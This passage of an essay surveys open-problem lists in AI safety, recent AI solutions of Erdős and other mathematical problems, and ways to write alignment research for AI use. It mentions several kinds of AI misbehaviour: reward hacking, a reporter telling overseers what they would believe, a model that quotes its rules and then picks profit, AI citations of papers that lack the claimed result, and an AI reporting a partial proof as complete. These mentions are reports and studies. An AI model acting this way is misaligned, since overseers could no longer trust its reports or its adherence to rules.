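Erdős's one-line questions also leave out what he mostly wanted from a solution, which was new ideas. *Erdös' Problems on Graphs*, another website, quotes him as valuing problems that had defeated good mathematicians for decades because they might need new ideas, which could lead to more general results and further problems. Someone who finds a loophole in the wording has solved the problem but contributed very little. This risk is small for a mathematician with a thousand other problems, but larger in alignment theory, where people want a theorem because of what it implies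 about AI systems and a loophole may remove that implication.

### Problem lists in AI safety

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, published a technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein in 2014. They wanted to know what people would have to understand to specify a reliable, smarter-than-human agent, even if computing power were unlimited. Their topics included logical uncertainty, decision theory, how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, and how to build an agent that accepts correction. Most of these were more like Hilbert's sixth problem than Erdős's problems, because the main task was to work out what the question was.

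The best result was the logical induction criterion of 2016, and Soares, who had posed the problem, helped to solve it. On the problem of getting an AI to accept correction, Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues published a list of requirements in 2015 and showed that their own proposal did not meet all of them. Philosophers later took up this question, which led to the 2024 theorems about shutdown. The decision theory that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2017 still lacks an exact account of what would have happened if a given program had produced a different output. In 2024 MIRI turned to policy and public communication, and its agent foundations team left. Anyone can still work on the open questions, but the team took much of the judgement about them with it.

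*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focused on problems that researchers could study on the machine-learning systems of the day. Its example is a cleaning robot that should not knock over a vase to finish faster, hide a mess to earn its reward, or experiment with a wet mop in an electrical socket. The robot should also behave sensibly in an unfamiliar building and do well on goals that are too time-consuming for people to check often, an early form of scalable oversight. The problems were not defined exactly, but each came with suggested experiments.

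Experimenters responded quickly. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind, including Leike, built tiny simulated worlds in which an AI agent saw one score while the researchers kept a hidden score that also counted safety. OpenAI released a set of environments for safe exploration in 2019. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues gave an exact definition of reward hacking, under which a proxy reward is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. They proved that if an agent may choose any behaviour, including random mixtures, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. This is perhaps the clearest case in AI safety of a list prompting work on a concept it had not defined, although people would probably have studied reward hacking anyway.

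In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, posed a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the camera, the people watching still see a diamond, though the AI's internal workings may register the theft. ARC proposed training a second system, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault from those internal workings, using cases in which people know the right answer. But a reporter that says what a person watching the camera would believe would also pass this training. The problem is to find a training method that reliably produces a reporter that says what the AI knows.

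ARC asked for methods that would work even in the worst case. Someone proposes a method, someone else looks for a plausible story in which it fails, and the proposer tries again. Refuting a proposal this way is fairly easy, but there is no test that confirms one, and no agreed definition of what an AI knows. In early 2022, ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 and received 197 proposals. Nobody solved the problem, but ARC paid out $274,000 in all, with no single prize above $20,000.

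A commenter in an online discussion later suggested having ChatGPT write and criticise entries for such a contest, since the judges could assess them as they had assessed human entries. That would work as long as the judges could keep up with the volume of text.

Experimenters took on an easier version of ARC's problem. Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) searched inside language models for a signal that, like truth, gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied in 2023 that this was a false solution, because many features unrelated to truth pass the same test. ARC turned to defining what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, one of the definitions its problem had lacked.

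The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with a list of research questions and grants for work on them. The list groups the questions by academic field, such as complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, so that specialists who have never worked on AI safety can find questions that suit them. This addresses a weakness of MIRI's agenda, which few outsiders took up. The first grants went to about 60 projects in eight countries in early 2026, and it is too soon to judge the results.

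| List | Exactness | How people check an answer | Stated motive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, 1900 | From fully exact (tetrahedra) to open-ended (physics) | Proof, if the question is exact | Advancing mathematics, with reasons for most entries | Agreed answers to about ten problems, disputes over several others |
| Erdős, mostly 20th century | Nearly always exact | Proof or counterexample, often in Lean | Seldom more than curiosity and hope of new ideas | 576 of 1,221 resolved by October 2026 |
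| MIRI, 2014 | Notions without definitions | Judgement, until someone supplies a definition | Understanding how to build a reliable agent smarter than people | One strong criterion, for logical uncertainty; most of the rest open |
| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Informal, with examples | Experiments on small systems | Preventing accidents with machine learning | Test environments, then a definition of reward hacking |
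| ARC, 2021 | One detailed scenario, with "knowledge" undefined | A counterexample refutes; nothing confirms | Learning what an AI knows and people cannot see | No solution, but new lines of research |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Varies by field | Varies by field | Bringing outside specialists into alignment | Grants to about 60 projects; too early for more |

No list of open problems in AI safety is nearly as exact as Erdős's. The vaguer lists did lead to definitions, but these were usually found by the people who posed the problems or by people close to them.

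### Why famous lists mislead

Hilbert's list is famous because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how such lists usually fare. Mathematicians and institutions have issued many others, and few have had comparable influence. The American defence research agency DARPA published its own list of 23 mathematical problems in 2008, and hardly anyone outside mathematics has heard of it.

Nobody could have predicted the influence of Hilbert's list, either. Grattan-Guinness quotes a report of "a rather desultory discussion" after the lecture, with only two comments. One came from Giuseppe Peano, who thought his colleagues had already essentially solved the second problem, on the consistency of arithmetic. Two weeks later Hilbert wrote to a friend about the congress and did not mention his lecture. Henri Poincaré, Hilbert's great rival, never explicitly worked on any of the 23 problems. Grattan-Guinness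 thinks the list's later fame has distorted mathematicians' view of what mattered in 1900, because it was a hurried, personal selection that largely neglected applied mathematics. Hilbert said that it is often impossible to judge a problem's value before someone solves it.

It is also unclear how much of the work on these problems the list caused. Bernhard Riemann had posed his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians would have kept trying to prove it without the list. Dehn solved the tetrahedron problem so quickly partly because he had been Hilbert's student. Hilbert could also advance careers, which gave ambitious young mathematicians a reason to choose his problems over other people's.

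The comparison is unfair to AI safety in one respect, since MIRI's agenda is only twelve years old. Twelve years after the Paris lecture, mathematicians had settled the tetrahedron problem and part of the eighteenth. They also believed they had settled the twenty-first, on differential equations, which Josip Plemelj had answered yes in 1908, but in 1989 Andrei Bolibrukh showed that the answer is no under a stricter reading. However, the case for preparing problems for AI systems assumes that there will not be seventy years to wait.

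The fame of whoever poses a problem should matter less when the solvers are AI systems. Hilbert wanted clear problems partly because a complicated one "repels us", but an AI system works on whatever it is assigned. The poser's skill still matters, especially for open-ended problems. If a mediocre theorist posed a hundred exact conjectures, they would mainly waste computing time, but a hundred questions as open-ended as Hilbert's sixth would waste the time of whoever read the answers.

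## What AI systems have done with listed problems since 2025

In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who had marked the problems as open on his website, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he had not known about. The literature search was useful, but it produced no new theorems.

The same month, though, Ernest Ryu, a mathematician then at UCLA, worked with ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about whether a well-known method for finding the lowest point of a function always finds it. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs with some correct steps, which he fed back to it before asking again. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later.

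In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-writing system, produced a Lean proof that settled Erdős problem 728. Mathematicians generally count this as the first Erdős problem that AI solved more or less by itself, though they soon found similar results with similar proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao hosts a public record of such cases on GitHub. It separates solutions that seem new from those later found in the literature. Tao observed at the time that the more of the work AI had done, the easier or less original the solution tended to be.

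That trade-off looked much weaker by the summer. In the spring Liam Price, an American amateur, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of an Erdős problem about a generalisation of prime numbers and got a solution, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). Then on 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture. Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he guessed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that the model was a general one and had no human input.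 Mathematicians soon built on the disproof, for instance to show that a related conjecture about sums and products fails for real numbers.

### First Proof

Companies choose which successes to announce, so a group of mathematicians set up First Proof to get better evidence. It used questions that mathematicians had encountered in their own research and had solved but not published. Anyone could try the first ten in February 2026, and more than half were solved within the week.

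*Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five of OpenAI's ten attempts were probably correct, and that the company had wrongly believed a sixth was correct. It is hard to say how much of this was the AI's doing, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand proofs after experts commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI admits that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation.

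The organisers ran the second batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three university systems that repeatedly call public models. Each had 24 hours and no human help. About thirty mathematicians graded the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them, and each solution had two or three referees. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, meaning it was essentially flawless or needed only minor repairs. The organisers had already checked that a group of cheaper models could not solve any of the ten.

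Problem 2 was a variant of a theorem by Richard Schwartz about how short a paper Möbius band can be. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew his published proof could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years. Three of the four systems solved it, all by adapting his proof. One copied parts of the argument line by line, including his labels, without citing him.

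Problem 3 was more open-ended: find the values of a probability p for which a certain inequality holds. The mathematicians who posed it had noticed a link to a well-known conjecture, which let them prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. The best AI solution didn't include this link, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values that seems to be new. The referees passed it. A proof checker could not have made that decision, because the problem doesn't specify how complete an answer has to be.

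Nobody made progress on problem 4, which is about maps between four-dimensional boxes. Larry Guth had solved it as a young researcher in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it.

The referees also noticed that the AI solutions tended to cover routine steps in great detail and the hardest ones only briefly, sometimes citing papers that do not contain the claimed result. This makes AI-written theory harder to check by reading, since a tired reader will be most convinced by the routine steps, which matter least.

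### July to November 2026

In July OpenAI released a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by GPT-5.6 Sol. The conjecture is that any network of dots and lines has a set of loops that together use every line exactly twice, provided that no single line is the only connection between two parts of the network. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that the prompt told the model to use up to 64 agents and to spend at least eight hours before giving up. The proof is short and mostly combines methods that people had already tried. Andrew Sutherland of MIT suspects that the problem's reputation for difficulty had kept people away, and he expects more "hard" problems to have easy solutions.

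On 19 July Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. A polynomial map moves each point in space by computing new coordinates from sums and products of the old ones. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured in 1939 that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first, so no two points can land in the same place. In Alpöge's example the determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points land in the same place.

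Kevin Buzzard says in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) that somebody had checked the example in Lean by the time he woke the next morning. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, was pleased that anyone could confirm the example but still wanted to know why it works.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed on 1 August. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra had resolved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems, in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

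OpenAI wrote that the tokens needed to find the solutions "to these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. That wording makes $2,000 the total, or about $200 per problem, although Willison (2026), in a blog post named after the announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to mean just under $2,000 for each. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much as Sol, so $400 per problem is more realistic.

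Some mathematicians objected to how OpenAI had presented the results. OpenAI originally claimed in its announcement that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the key argument in the sphere-packing result came from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller and a collaborator, and the group theory result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Miller called OpenAI's presentation research misconduct. OpenAI changed the wording and promised small updates to the paper. The model therefore had more human work to draw on than the announcement implied, although this doesn't make the theorems false.

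On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, a single agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. allAfrica's *Ai Smashes the Foundations of the Global Kingdom of Mathematics* reports that each result took about three hours of computing time and that about 300 were formally verified.

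The most celebrated result concerns the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros of Riemann's function stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Some of the papers needed correction, and OpenAI withdrew others, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). Roman Sauer writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a favourite trick of his, from a paper with Sabine Braun, appeared in two solutions to problems that "could not be farther apart".

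On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the next day. He published it only as Lean code because a machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Alpöge's account of how he found his claimed proof is unusually relevant to handing partial work to AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He does not yet understand all of Claude's part. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the idea that a human's approach to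 a problem can greatly help an AI system that is better at carrying it out.

OpenAI claims to have found the exact limit on how efficiently computers can multiply matrices, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news report from late November. OpenAI and Anthropic have also separately presented proofs on VP versus VNP, a fundamental question about which calculations are hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose blog post the report describes, says that researchers can barely keep up.

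### Counting the failures

Tao described the early record to Quanta as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". A theorist deciding whether to rely on AI needs to know about the failures too, but only a few tests report them.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is the most careful study. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures he thought most interesting and difficult among those still open in August 2026. Five AI models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to deliver a Lean proof of the conjecture or its negation. GPT-6 Astra resolved two. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

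Further attempts with bigger budgets brought Astra's total to five, at a computing cost of more than $220,000. One was Erdős's problem 1, which he had worked on since 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers, none larger than N, in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8, ...) have this property, with N equal to half of 2ⁿ. Erdős thought N could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that N can fall below any positive fraction of 2ⁿ if n is large enough.

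| Test | Who chose the problems | Tried | Solved | How people know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, 2025 | Tao and three colleagues | 67 | 23 small improvements on the best known result | A score for each answer |
| Google DeepMind's proof agent, 2026 | Whoever had already written Erdős problems in Lean | 353 statements | 9 statements | Lean |
| First Proof, second batch | Mathematicians who had solved them | 10 | 7, by at least one of four systems | Two or three referees each |
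| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | OpenAI | Not published | 10 | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Bloom | 68 | 2 within the budget, 5 with repeated attempts | Lean |

Five solutions for $220,000 is $44,000 each, more than a hundred times what OpenAI's ten results seem to have cost. Much of the difference comes from selection. OpenAI picked its ten after they had succeeded. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged, in a comment in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the company had tried other major problems without success and hadn't spent much on each. Bloom chose from the problems left after AI had solved some of the best-known ones, and his test required the models to write their proofs in Lean within the budget. Settling a question that a theorist happens to care about probably costs something in between, though the cost will vary enormously.

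Retrying a conjecture has had limited benefit. Astra settled two of Bloom's conjectures every time it tried them, two others in one attempt out of three, and problem 1 in two out of four. It made 172 complete attempts at 56 more and settled none of them. So it makes sense for a theorist to try a conjecture a few times and then move on, perhaps to a different way of stating it.

These rates may change. The second-newest models that Adamczewski and Bloom tested scored zero, and OpenAI's October results came from a model that outsiders cannot test.

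### Solving a statement that nobody meant

Misformalisation happens when a formal statement differs from the question its author meant to ask. An AI system can then produce a correct proof of the wrong statement. Problem 728 came close to this. In its loose wording, it asks for infinitely many triples of whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. The numbers a and b must not be too small compared with n, and a + b must exceed n by more than a multiple of the logarithm of n. When a equals n, both products become n! × b!, so the first always divides the second and there are infinitely many trivial solutions.

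Erdős can't have meant that. People who discuss the problems on Bloom's website worked out that a and b should also stay clearly below n, and the AI systems solved this harder version in January.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran an agent on the 700 Erdős problems then marked as open, and mathematicians graded 200 of its answers. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős was evidently asking.

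Sometimes no one can tell which version of a problem is right. The nine statements that Google DeepMind's later proof agent settled include part of problem 741. That problem concerns a set A of whole numbers for which the sums of two members have positive density, which roughly means that they make up a positive share of all whole numbers. The question is whether A can always be divided into two parts so that the sums from each part also have positive density.

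"Density" has several exact meanings. For example, numbers that begin with the digit 1 make up a ninth of all numbers up to 999 but about five-ninths of those up to 1,999, and their share keeps swinging between these values as the numbers get larger. The top of the swing is called the upper density and the bottom the lower density. If the share settles down to a single value, that value is the exact density. For problem 741, the agent proved that the answer is yes for upper density and no for exact density. At least one of these proofs must therefore address a different question from the one Erdős had in mind. The question for lower density is still open.

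Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems that the nine statements unambiguously settled. Two more remain open because the agent resolved only some parts or a variant.

Proof-checking software is very good at catching a different sort of error. In FrontierMath Erdős, a program confirmed that each submission proved exactly the statement in a trusted file, without redefining any terms or adding assumptions. This prevents the AI system from cheating, but it can't catch mistakes in the trusted file. Bloom read every machine-written statement to check that it matched the original problem. This check was easier for the Riemann hypothesis, which has a short and famous statement, and mathematicians could then trust 17.4 million lines of code that no one had read.

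Alignment theory has few statements like that. Suppose a theorist asks an AI system to prove that every agent meeting five conditions will accept being switched off. If the conditions contradict one another, no agent can meet them, so the theorem is vacuously true and Lean would accept the proof. The theorist can guard against this by also asking for an example of an agent that meets the conditions and does something useful, though someone would need to read the example too.

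### What carries over to alignment theory

AI systems can now attempt precisely stated problems cheaply. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten problems in First Proof's second batch, or about $12 each, and the most expensive university system cost about $480 per problem. A theorist with three candidate definitions of an agent, who expects each to have ten properties, could have one of these systems attempt all thirty conjectures for between $350 and $14,400. Two years ago, working through them would have been a large part of a doctorate. Newer models would probably do better.

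Checking the proofs may well take more work than generating them. First Proof needed about thirty mathematicians to check 39 solutions, and the organisers had trouble finding enough. A theorist who states the thirty conjectures in Lean needs to read only the statements, because Lean checks the proofs. This is a good reason to learn Lean or to work with someone who has.

Many of the best results since May have been disproofs. Erdős's conjectures about unit distances and in problem 1 were false, as was Keller's conjecture about polynomial maps. The people who posed problem 7 in First Proof's second batch spent two or three hours trying to prove something about a structure they had just defined, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Theorists are presumably wrong at least as often about concepts they invented last year, so they should ask AI systems to look for counterexamples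 as well as proofs.

People who call early work redundant are right that routine lemmas can wait for AI, but a proof that needs a new method may still be worth finding now. With Schwartz's proof available, three AI systems took a day to solve a problem that might otherwise have taken years. AI proofs also used Miller's 2016 argument, Sauer's trick and the two papers on group theory. A lemma proved by a standard technique in 2026 would save an AI system about an hour. One that introduces a technique might let it solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, although nobody has tested this by withholding the key papers.

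Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems tended to do best on problems whose structure resembled results already in the literature. Agent foundations has a small literature, so an AI system has little to draw on when a question uses only that field's vocabulary. If a theorist can restate the question in terms of probability, game theory or complexity theory, the system can use methods already developed in those fields. This is another reason to divide questions among established fields, as the Alignment Project does.

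People still pose most of the questions. Mathew suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Alpöge, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures, and OpenAI's staff decided what to put in the prompts. Buzzard said in July that when people try to get machines to ask questions, the results are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false". The mathematician Christian Hesse said in Heute's *KI löst Mathe-Rätsel* that doctoral theses should now give more weight to developing new questions.

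There are hints that AI systems can do more than solve listed problems. In 2025 Jordan Ellenberg and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a particular kind of large structure among the ways of shuffling a pack of cards. When they studied the program it wrote, they found enormous higher-dimensional cubes that nobody had known were there. The search wasn't for cubes, and the mathematicians had to recognise them, but they wouldn't have seen them without AlphaEvolve.

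Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark doesn't measure this ability either. The benchmarks that drew attention to AI theorem-proving would not detect whether a system had become good at choosing definitions.

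## Writing alignment research so that AI systems can use it

As long as people choose most of the definitions in a theory, an AI system's work on it depends on what the system can find out about their choices. Text can reach the system in four ways. Developers can include it in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. They can also use it for fine-tuning, further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Search software can retrieve passages from a collection and give them to the model along with a question. Finally, someone can put the text in the prompt.

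### What each route demands of a text

Authors can do little to influence pretraining except publish early, in public and in plain text. Even then, a single paper probably has only a small effect on the model. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) added between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of artificial documents late in pretraining to change how models behave. Twenty theory papers of 20,000 tokens each come to 400,000 tokens, less than half the smallest amount they used. But teaching a model a fact may take less text than changing its motives.

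In the main experiment, models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. Some models first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules. All the models then trained on examples of correct choices that involved only five of the rules. In the largest model, with about 110 billion parameters, the documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%. In a model a quarter of the size, they raised it from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank when the documents described those two rules in general terms without showing anyone following them. So a theorist who wants models to use a definition should publish worked cases along with it. Even that may not be enough. In a version of the experiment with reinforcement learning, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the more profitable ship.

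Fine-tuning needs examples of the work itself, such as a flawed definition with an expert's criticism of it. The examples also have to be consistent. Models trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time after fine-tuning on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

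Published papers contain few examples of this kind because they can condense years of thought into ten pages. The forum post *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* suggests that researchers record how they work by saving their documents' edit histories and recording their meetings and screens. A model could then be trained to predict the next change an author made to a draft. Researchers could also narrate their work aloud. Neel Nanda, who studies how neural networks work internally, estimated that this would make his work take 10–20% longer. The post acknowledges that many people would find constant recording unsettling and that a leak could do real damage.

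Retrieval systems usually split documents into passages and select those closest in meaning to the question. A passage that begins "this fails for the reason given above" is hard to understand without the earlier text. Each passage should therefore name its subject, define its symbols and use the ordinary term for each concept at least once.

The prompt gives a person the most control. It suits a deliberately arranged record of a few dozen pages, and it can include material nobody wants to publish. But a model knows only what the prompt contains about a project, unless it learned more in training or can look it up, so omissions matter most here.

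### Code and mathematical philosophy

In *LLMs for Alignment Research*, Abram Demski (2024), who works on agent foundations, reported that AI models in early 2024 could help a theorist with code but hardly at all with theory. He found the difference puzzling, since programming and mathematical philosophy both turn loose descriptions into formal ones. When a model wrote bad code, he could keep pointing out the faults until the code worked, but when he discussed theory, the model agreed enthusiastically and summarised his own points back to him. Its attempts at structured reasoning were usually wrong.

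This was Demski's impression from his own use, mostly of versions of Claude older than Claude 3. He thought that scarcer training data and greater difficulty might each explain part of it. He also suggested that, because these models help beginners more than experts, he might be a worse programmer than safety researcher. Another likely reason is that broken code usually fails visibly, while a bad definition of agency can go unnoticed for years.

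He mainly proposed pairing safety researchers with engineers who build AI tools, at any scale from a two-person team to two organisations. The researchers would test the tools on their own agendas. He thought this mattered because people whose whole approach to alignment is to automate alignment research can easily lose track of what they are automating. For the same reason, he disliked OpenAI's goal of an automated alignment researcher and wanted AI that collaborates with people.

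He also wanted a better way to correct models than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A researcher would highlight the faulty part of an answer and choose or write a correction. The system would draft a general rule to prevent the same fault and show examples of how the rule would change other answers, and the researcher would revise the rule until its side effects looked acceptable. Demski had seen such side effects in his conversations with Claude. Its developers had trained it to know about Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, and it kept proposing that method as the solution to every alignment problem.

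His third idea was to connect models to proof checkers so that the models could formalise parts of a user's argument. When a commenter objected that people planning data centres would also like a better collaborator, Demski conceded that, of his proposals, this one was the most likely to advance AI in general.

In another exchange, Demski said that models were worse than useless for his work on when one agent can justifiably trust another, because they made up proofs that looked good. He thought that models that didn't do this could help a lot. The sceptic in the exchange expected AI to become extremely good at proving theorems, but was much more pessimistic about it finding the right formal representation of an idea. Demski replied that proving new theorems also involves new concepts.

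Demski's 2025 post *Anti-Slop Interventions?* discusses John Wentworth's argument that the most likely path to catastrophe is "slop", meaning AI work that looks right but is wrong, rather than scheming. Demski found this plausible and thought it gave capabilities and alignment researchers a shared interest in fixing the problem.

The sceptic's forecast has held up fairly well. Kearns and Roth (2026) report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from high-level sketches. In *LLMs in Math 2026*, the mathematician Aaron Pixton (2026) still finds coding the most straightforward use. He thinks 2026 is the year AI became a net benefit to his understanding of mathematics, though a small one. A commenter replying in March 2026 to the forum question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* is even less enthusiastic,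 saying that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs simple experiments well but has mediocre taste, and that the rest of its help is mostly "Google Search Plus Plus". These are individual opinions, and AI's mathematical results improved a great deal after March.

### The dataset and the chatbot

People have been collecting alignment research for machines to read since at least 2022. For *Researching Alignment Research*, Kirchner and colleagues (2022) gathered about 89 million tokens of it from papers, forum posts, transcripts and other sources. They clustered the articles into subfields and trained a classifier to find relevant articles they had missed. They hoped to build tools for researchers later. In the meantime, as they wrote in *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, they hoped the analysis would help funders and newcomers find their way around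 the field.

The AISafety.info team then took up the collection, known as the Alignment Research Dataset, and tried to favour quality over quantity. The Hugging Face version, StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, contains 14,271 documents, and its maintainers call it a work in progress. One maintainer has since said that this copy is out of date and that the software does not yet collect comments. The missing comments are a loss for alignment theory, since many of the objections are made in forum comments.

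The team also built a chatbot on top of the dataset. According to its announcement, *AI Safety Chatbot*, the system breaks documents into fixed-size chunks and stores them in a database. It retrieves the chunks most similar to a user's question and gives them to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. Readers can hover over jargon to see human-written, one-sentence definitions. The announcement calls the chatbot a very early prototype that may still give inaccurate answers.

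Neither project showed that it helped anyone do research. *Introducing AlignmentSearch* claims that the chatbot's predecessor answered questions about existing work as well as or better than GPT-4 and Bing. A member of the chatbot's team, replying under Demski's post, expected the chatbot to be useful at first for consulting existing knowledge. The AISafety.info team did contribute to one experiment. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a study of how writing about AI affects models, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) thank the team for the labelled collection of safety literature they used.

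A newer project relies much more on AI models. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes how a former quantitative trader started from about 350 papers and collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Claude then read, summarised and tagged those it was confident were about AI safety. The resulting collection covers nearly 4,000 papers and is short enough for an AI with a particular problem to go through every entry and choose which papers to read in full. The former trader has found it quite helpful for planning projects and finding data, but nobody has tested it. Because the collection was built by following citations, it misses many of the blog posts in which agent foundations researchers do much of their arguing.

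### What a usable record contains

These collections hold what people published. A theorist who wants to leave something better can write down at least five other things.

- Definitions together with the alternatives people rejected. Someone who sees only the logical induction criterion may take its continuity requirement for a technicality and drop it. The record should say that without it a trader could profit from sentences about their own prices.
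- Failed attempts and why they failed. "We found a counterexample" should stop anyone from trying again, while "we gave up after an afternoon" should not. A bare list of failures makes the two look the same.
- The motive for each problem. Hilbert's thirteenth problem got a correct answer to what may have been the wrong question, and one sentence about what he wanted the result for might have prevented this.
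- Dependencies between results. If a definition changes, the next researcher needs to know which theorems go with it.
- Formal statements in Lean, beside a plan in ordinary language. Lean can't confirm that a statement expresses what its author meant, so the plan should explain each part of it.

A plan also makes it easier to divide up the work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that an early version of Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem maintained the plan themselves, but they began with a published proof.

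The note below is invented, though its mathematics is correct. It concerns the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or defer to a person. This is roughly how it might look in a notebook:

> Robot should defer to anyone who makes fewer mistakes than it does. Works for the ±10 example. Prove in general? Also, what if it doesn't know how reliable she is?

A version that an AI system could use might read:

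> People who oversee AI make mistakes, and we want to know how many they can make before a robot does better by ignoring them. Let U be the value of an action to the person. The robot knows only U's probability distribution, and when it defers, she gives the wrong answer with probability e. Let G be the average of max(U, 0) and H the average of max(−U, 0). We proved by hand that if G + H > 0, deferring is at least as good as both acting without asking and not acting exactly when e ≤ min(G, H)/(G + H). The proof assumes that U has a finite average and that e doesn't vary with U. We rejected the simpler rule of deferring to anyone who errs less often than you do. It holds if every action is worth +10 or −10, but fails if U is spread evenly from −10 to 90. The robot is then wrong 10% of the time but should defer only if e is below about 1.2%, because its own mistakes lose at most 10 and most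 of hers lose more. We don't yet know when a robot that doesn't know e could learn it from her answers to many requests. We tried counting how often she says yes, but this fails if every action is equally likely to be good or bad, because she then says yes half the time whatever e is.

The Lean part can be very short:

```
theorem defer_best_iff (G H e : ℝ) (h : 0 < G + H) :
    (G - H ≤ (1 - e) * G - e * H ∧ 0 ≤ (1 - e) * G - e * H)
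      ↔ e ≤ min G H / (G + H) := by
  sorry
```

The word "sorry" marks a missing proof. The plan beside the theorem should state that the theorem covers only the algebra, and that a second theorem must define G and H as averages and show that deferring is worth (1 − e)G − eH. Otherwise an AI system could prove the first theorem and report the whole claim as proved.

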